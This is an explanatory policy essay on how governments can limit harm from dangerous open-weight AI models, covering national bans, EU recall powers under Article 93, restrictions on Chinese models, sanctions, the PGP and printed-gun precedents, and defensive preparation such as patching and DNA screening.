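A national law can't bind every developer capable of publishing a dangerous model. Suppose an American company could publish one in January and a Chinese company could publish a similar one in July. If only the United States forbids publication, the first release is delayed by six months. If only China forbids it, there is no delay, because the American model is already out. If both do, the delay lasts until a developer in a third country catches up.

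The leading American developers already keep their best models closed, so an American ban on publishing them would have little effect for now. A Chinese ban would have more effect, since many of the strongest open models come from China, but the automatic licences in Announcement 48 suggest that the Chinese government doesn't want one.

A rule in one country can still reduce the risk when several developers are close together. In the earlier example of five developers who each have a 0.16 chance of publishing a harmful model by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 0.58. If three of them are in a country whose reviewers catch 90% of such mistakes, that chance falls to 0.33. If all five face the same review, it falls to 0.08. These figures assume that errors are independent and that no developer moves abroad to avoid the review.

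Governments can make it harder for AI companies to move abroad. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, had already relocated to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese regulators still had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk expects the new export rules to give regulators a more direct way to stop such sales.

If a country acts alone, its companies also lose users to foreign open models, and its hospitals and security teams may come to depend on models that its own reviewers never approved. To spread the burden, MacCarthy proposes making safety review a condition of selling any model in the United States, whether open or closed, foreign or domestic. This could influence a company such as Alibaba, which wants American customers, but it would have less influence on a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere.

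MacCarthy also thinks that the United States and China could cooperate if they kept to narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Announcement 48 gives this view some support. Alongside its AI entries, it would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, and American officials share MOFCOM's stated worry about non-state actors. The two governments could agree on a common test for those dangers, and on delaying publication of any model that fails it, without settling their disputes over chips or distillation. Each would still need a way to check that the other was applying the test to its own companies.

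## Government measures after publication

Once people in many countries have copies of a model, no government can collect them all. But a government can make the model harder to find, rent or use openly. It can also punish people who misuse the model and prepare for attacks. An order to the developer affects the fewest copies. Orders to websites and hosting companies affect more, and a ban on use also covers organisations that run their own copies. Governments can sanction or prosecute some people abroad. Better defences can protect against attacks that use any copy, including copies nobody knows about.

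### The EU's power to order a recall

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures. The AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, can hold talks with the developer before requesting any measure.

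Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop anyone in the supply chain from making an AI system available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to get users to return a system to its provider, or to take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions refer to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, although Article 93 uses the same terms for models. Because the definitions depend on a measure's aim rather than its success, a developer could probably comply by making a serious attempt at a recall, even if most copies stayed in use.

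A developer that gives a model away is still subject to the law. According to SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, making a model available on the market includes supplying it free of charge, but only as part of a commercial activity. Alibaba and Moonshot, which publish models partly to win customers, would probably meet that condition, though a volunteer who posts an altered copy as a hobby might not.

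The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request under Article 93 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since August 2026. The 3% limit applies only to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Alibaba's is more than €100 billion, so its maximum fine would be over €3 billion. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe would be much harder. A foreign developer whose model poses systemic risk has to appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact, but the developer may still have no money there to seize.

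### What a recall order could achieve

Before ordering Moonshot to recall Kimi K3, the Commission would normally have to give it at least ten working days to respond. Users could save copies in that time, as they did with WizardLM-2 within about a day of its release. After the order, Moonshot could close its API to Europeans, delete its pages on Hugging Face and other sites, and ask its known customers to stop using the model, but it could not delete anyone else's copy.

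Article 93 applies to the model's developer, so the Commission would need other laws to reach most hosts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national authorities can order a website to act against illegal content, and the website must tell them what it did. It is unclear whether a recalled model counts as illegal content. National authorities can also order a business to withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, usually within 15 working days. Such an order could apply to a European company whose customer service runs on K3, even if the company had never dealt with Moonshot.

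For a model as large as K3, these orders together could end most open use in Europe, because few people can afford to run it themselves. A host outside Europe could keep selling access to customers elsewhere. Hugging Face might remove the files worldwide to avoid keeping separate versions of its site, but people could still share them over BitTorrent. The orders would have the least effect on a criminal group that already had the weights and its own chips.

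An order can stop a company's service without affecting its published model, as happened in Italy in January 2025. After the country's data protection authority questioned how DeepSeek handled personal data, the DeepSeek app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The authority then ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Italians could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on their own machines without sending the company any data.

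### Bans on use

A government can also make it illegal to use or possess a model. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Such a ban is easier to justify when a tool has no lawful purpose. Few governments would want to prosecute someone for keeping a copy of Qwen, which can also translate documents and write software.

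The United States has started by restricting its own agencies. In an order dated 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The order excludes national security systems, and agencies can request an exception if, for example, removal would disrupt a critical function, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Many contractors must also check the products they supply to the government or use in its work, including those from subcontractors. They have three business days to report any DeepSeek technology they find, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting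 Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

Several of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own app, which can send users' prompts and personal details to servers in China. An agency that runs the weights on its own machines avoids this, unless the software around the model sends data out. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or security flaws, which could affect downloaded copies too.

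On 20 November Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, recommended that Congress or federal agencies bar all Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They would also ban these models from federal systems and stop organisations from using federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the bans on use in federal systems and contracts would include a narrow waiver process.

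The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. In their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's November report (2026), the chairmen argue that AI models will be harder to remove. An engineer can find a radio on a mobile phone mast, but a company can rename a model, alter it and put it inside another product.

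Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor programming tool, built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. The chairmen therefore also want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. Such a list would help a company find a banned model quickly if its suppliers told the truth.

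### Who a ban would reach

The main objection to a national ban is that it would restrict lawful users without stopping foreign attackers. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek from South Korean offices would not have prevented that attacker from using the model.

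Lawful users would pay more or do without. According to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that extreme, a company that spends $10,000 a month on a Chinese model would pay $300,000 for the same amount of text from an American one. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that OpenRouter's American customers requested came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure excludes companies that run models privately, so lawful use is probably larger.

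In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says an outright ban would also face a legal challenge on free-speech grounds, and Daniel Remler of CNAS warns that it could harm start-ups that rely on Chinese models. Both suggest rules for companies that do business with the government, along with public warnings about security risks. A company could then still use a Chinese model if it gave up government contracts, which would be a serious penalty for a defence supplier but would not affect criminals.

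Supporters of restrictions can reply that governments could affect most commercial use without finding every copy. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on American service providers' machines. Bot Mutiny reports that one of these models handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. A government can send an order to Airbnb or its providers, and they would probably obey.

Large users can also respond before there is a law. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk". DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system might take up to six months.

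The reply is convincing if the aim is to reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers or to keep a faulty model out of a power station. It is much less convincing as an answer to the objection about attackers, since Airbnb's support assistant was never likely to help anyone make a weapon. To reduce deliberate misuse, governments would do better to focus on companies that rent out computing power or sell access to models. They could require hosts to check who their heaviest customers are, watch for attacks and close accounts. This would hinder criminals who can't run a large model themselves, without forcing every lawful user to give up the model.

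A general ban on Chinese models is also poorly targeted at misuse, because it would cover a harmless Chinese translation model but not a dangerous American open model. In July the chairmen had called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Their ban for certain infrastructure functions is closer to that aim than their ban for all federal contract work, which could stop a contractor from using Qwen to summarise public documents. Uren calls the report's account of the specific security risks "a bit handwavy", and notes that DoorDash already treats its models' outputs as untrusted.

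### Sanctions and the Entity List

The United States can also punish a foreign developer after a release to make the next release harder. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", as Uren reported. Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights a few days later.

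An Entity List designation restricts American sales to a company, but it doesn't forbid Americans to download the company's models, and it may do little to stop the company from publishing them. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company has since published several leading open models. According to the chairmen, US government testers called one of them the most capable open model for hacking so far. Z.ai might have published even stronger models without the listing.

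Officials were already reluctant to blacklist more Chinese companies. An interagency committee had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 others for blacklisting in 2025, but the Commerce Department held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). As of June 2026, the department had made no additions to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

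The penalties that followed Bessent's threat hit other companies. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese firms connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. They were Ding's start-up, its investor MiraclePlus, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department used a law against trade-secret theft that the United States had applied only once before, and never to Chinese firms, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The Commerce Department's November listing of the cloud company Megaspeed also covered six affiliates, Tom's Hardware reported. The November rule on rented chips seems to have hurt Moonshot more, since the company reportedly gave up its Indonesian chip deal because of it.

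The trade-secrets law would be harder to use against distillation than against Ding's start-up. Any approved customer can get answers from a hosted model, so a court might not treat those answers as secrets. The case would be stronger if Moonshot had extracted hidden reasoning, as OpenAI alleges.

The Treasury could go further and forbid Americans from doing any business with Moonshot. That would probably make American cloud companies drop any service involving payments to Moonshot. But the main sanctions law exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

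Sanctions can also bring retaliation. A week after the October sanctions, China's commerce ministry proposed rules that would let it restrict trade, investment and travel by foreign companies it accuses of stealing Chinese trade secrets. Steptoe sees the draft as part of a longer effort to protect Chinese technology, so the sanctions may not have caused it.

### Prosecuting misuse

Breaking into a computer is a crime whichever model the attacker uses, so governments can prosecute misuse without banning the model. Prosecution across borders is sometimes possible, although slow. In July 2026 a British court sentenced two members of Scattered Spider to five and a half years each for their part in a 2024 attack on Transport for London. Finnish police had detained another alleged member in April and sent him to the United States in June. A hacker in a country that refuses to hand over suspects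 would face much less risk of prosecution.

The outcome of a prosecution is also hard to predict. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but the judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. Someone who steals model weights might expect a heavier sentence, but that would not recover weights already posted.

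### PGP and the printed gun

American officials have tried before to control files that people had already copied. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people uploaded it to the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence. US Customs began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993.

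The investigation didn't stop the program from spreading. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally send abroad. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. The following year, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program. In 2000 the United States relaxed most of its controls on encryption software.

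A large AI model could be easier to control than PGP. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on an ordinary computer, so users needed no host that a government could pressure. Nobody could publish Kimi K3 as a printed book, as was done with PGP. With one character for each of its 2.8 trillion weights and 3,000 characters to a page, the model would fill more than 900 million pages.

The stakes differ too. PGP mainly protected its users' privacy, and the government worried that it could no longer read their messages. Officials also had good reason to relax the rules, because banks and online shops needed strong encryption. Their decision to do so doesn't show that a government should accept a model that helps people make biological weapons.

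The second case began in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol made with a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them broke arms export rules. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and others reposted them on file-sharing sites.

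Defense Distributed sued in 2015, but the courts refused to let it post the files while the case continued. In 2018 the Trump administration settled with the group and agreed to let it publish. Defense Distributed put its files online on 27 July, but several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement four days later. Wilson began selling the files directly to American customers instead.

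In 2020 the US government moved most computer files for making guns from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. The new rules require a licence to post certain gun files online if a 3D printer or other machine can readily use them, although published material is usually exempt from export controls. The rules took full effect in 2021, after a federal appeals court ruled that judges had no power to review the change. Officials could use them as a model for requiring a licence to publish dangerous AI weights. But the court didn't decide whether the gun rule violates freedom of speech, so courts could still strike down a similar rule for weights.

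The gun rule has made open publication riskier for a known American group, but it has not removed the designs from the internet. Hobbyists have since designed better printed guns, including the FGC-9, which a designer in Europe released in 2020. Stopping the first publisher should achieve more for AI, because only a few organisations can train a model close to the frontier, while a skilled hobbyist can design a new gun on a home computer.

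Published AI models also differ from printable gun files in how much harm they can do. Someone who downloads the files for the Liberator pistol still has to print and assemble it and find ammunition, and Americans can often buy a better gun in a shop. A published model can work on thousands of tasks at once, and its worst uses could kill far more people than a pistol. A government might therefore accept a mostly ineffective takedown of gun files but need other protections against a dangerous model.

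### Preparing for copies that stay in use

Fixing the software that attackers target is the most general protection against hacking, because it works whichever AI model they use. AI is already giving maintainers more to fix. According to Uren's newsletter, the developers of the Linux kernel disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July 2026, many of them probably found with AI tools. Attackers can exploit each flaw on a Linux system until its operator installs the fix.

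Governments can shorten the time it takes to fix vulnerable systems. A 2021 directive from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, generally gave federal agencies two weeks to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were already using. In the earlier example, defenders who fixed half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months still had a quarter left after four months. If funding and deadlines doubled their speed, about 6% would be left after the same period. Owners of machines that will never get a fix need to replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

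Defenders can start finding and patching flaws earlier if they have access to a closed model before similar weights become public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme already give selected organisations such access. Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of the House Homeland Security Committee in May 2026, and the committee concluded that federal defenders need to be able to use such models for this work. Large software companies are the obvious first recipients. Besides access, small hospitals and volunteer maintainers would need people to check the model's findings, and governments could pay for a shared team to do this.

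Screening DNA orders can stop a biological attack between the design and the laboratory work. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This works whether the customer got help from Kimi K3, a closed model or a textbook. Many large suppliers already screen orders, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

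Screening can also miss disguised orders. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Governments could require all suppliers to screen orders, test suppliers with similar disguised orders, and make them share warnings, so that a customer can't buy separate pieces of a virus from different companies. Governments would also need rules for desktop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

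Screening won't stop everyone, and a vaccine for a new pathogen may arrive too late. Governments can prepare without knowing which pathogen to expect by storing good masks, improving ventilation and testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses. These measures also help against natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if no AI-assisted attack ever comes.

Emergency plans can set their deadlines by how long open models take to match closed ones. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete software attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. A government that had counted on six months to prepare would have been a month late, so plans should use the shortest credible estimate.

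On 1 December 2026, UK testers reported that two closed models could break into a well-protected simulated network. A government that allows four months from that date would aim to have its main protections ready by the start of April 2027. The deadline should be earlier if the government counts from the first model's release, which is how the testers measure the gap.

In the first month, testers could tell software makers and infrastructure operators, in confidence, which weaknesses the models had exploited. Over the next two months, operators could use early access to find and fix similar weaknesses in their own systems. In the fourth month, they could disconnect machines they still hadn't fixed, practise restoring data from backups and agree with hosting companies on how to report attacks. If someone stole and posted a closed model's weights, operators would not have these months to prepare,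 so each operator also needs to know in advance which machines it can disconnect within hours without stopping essential services.
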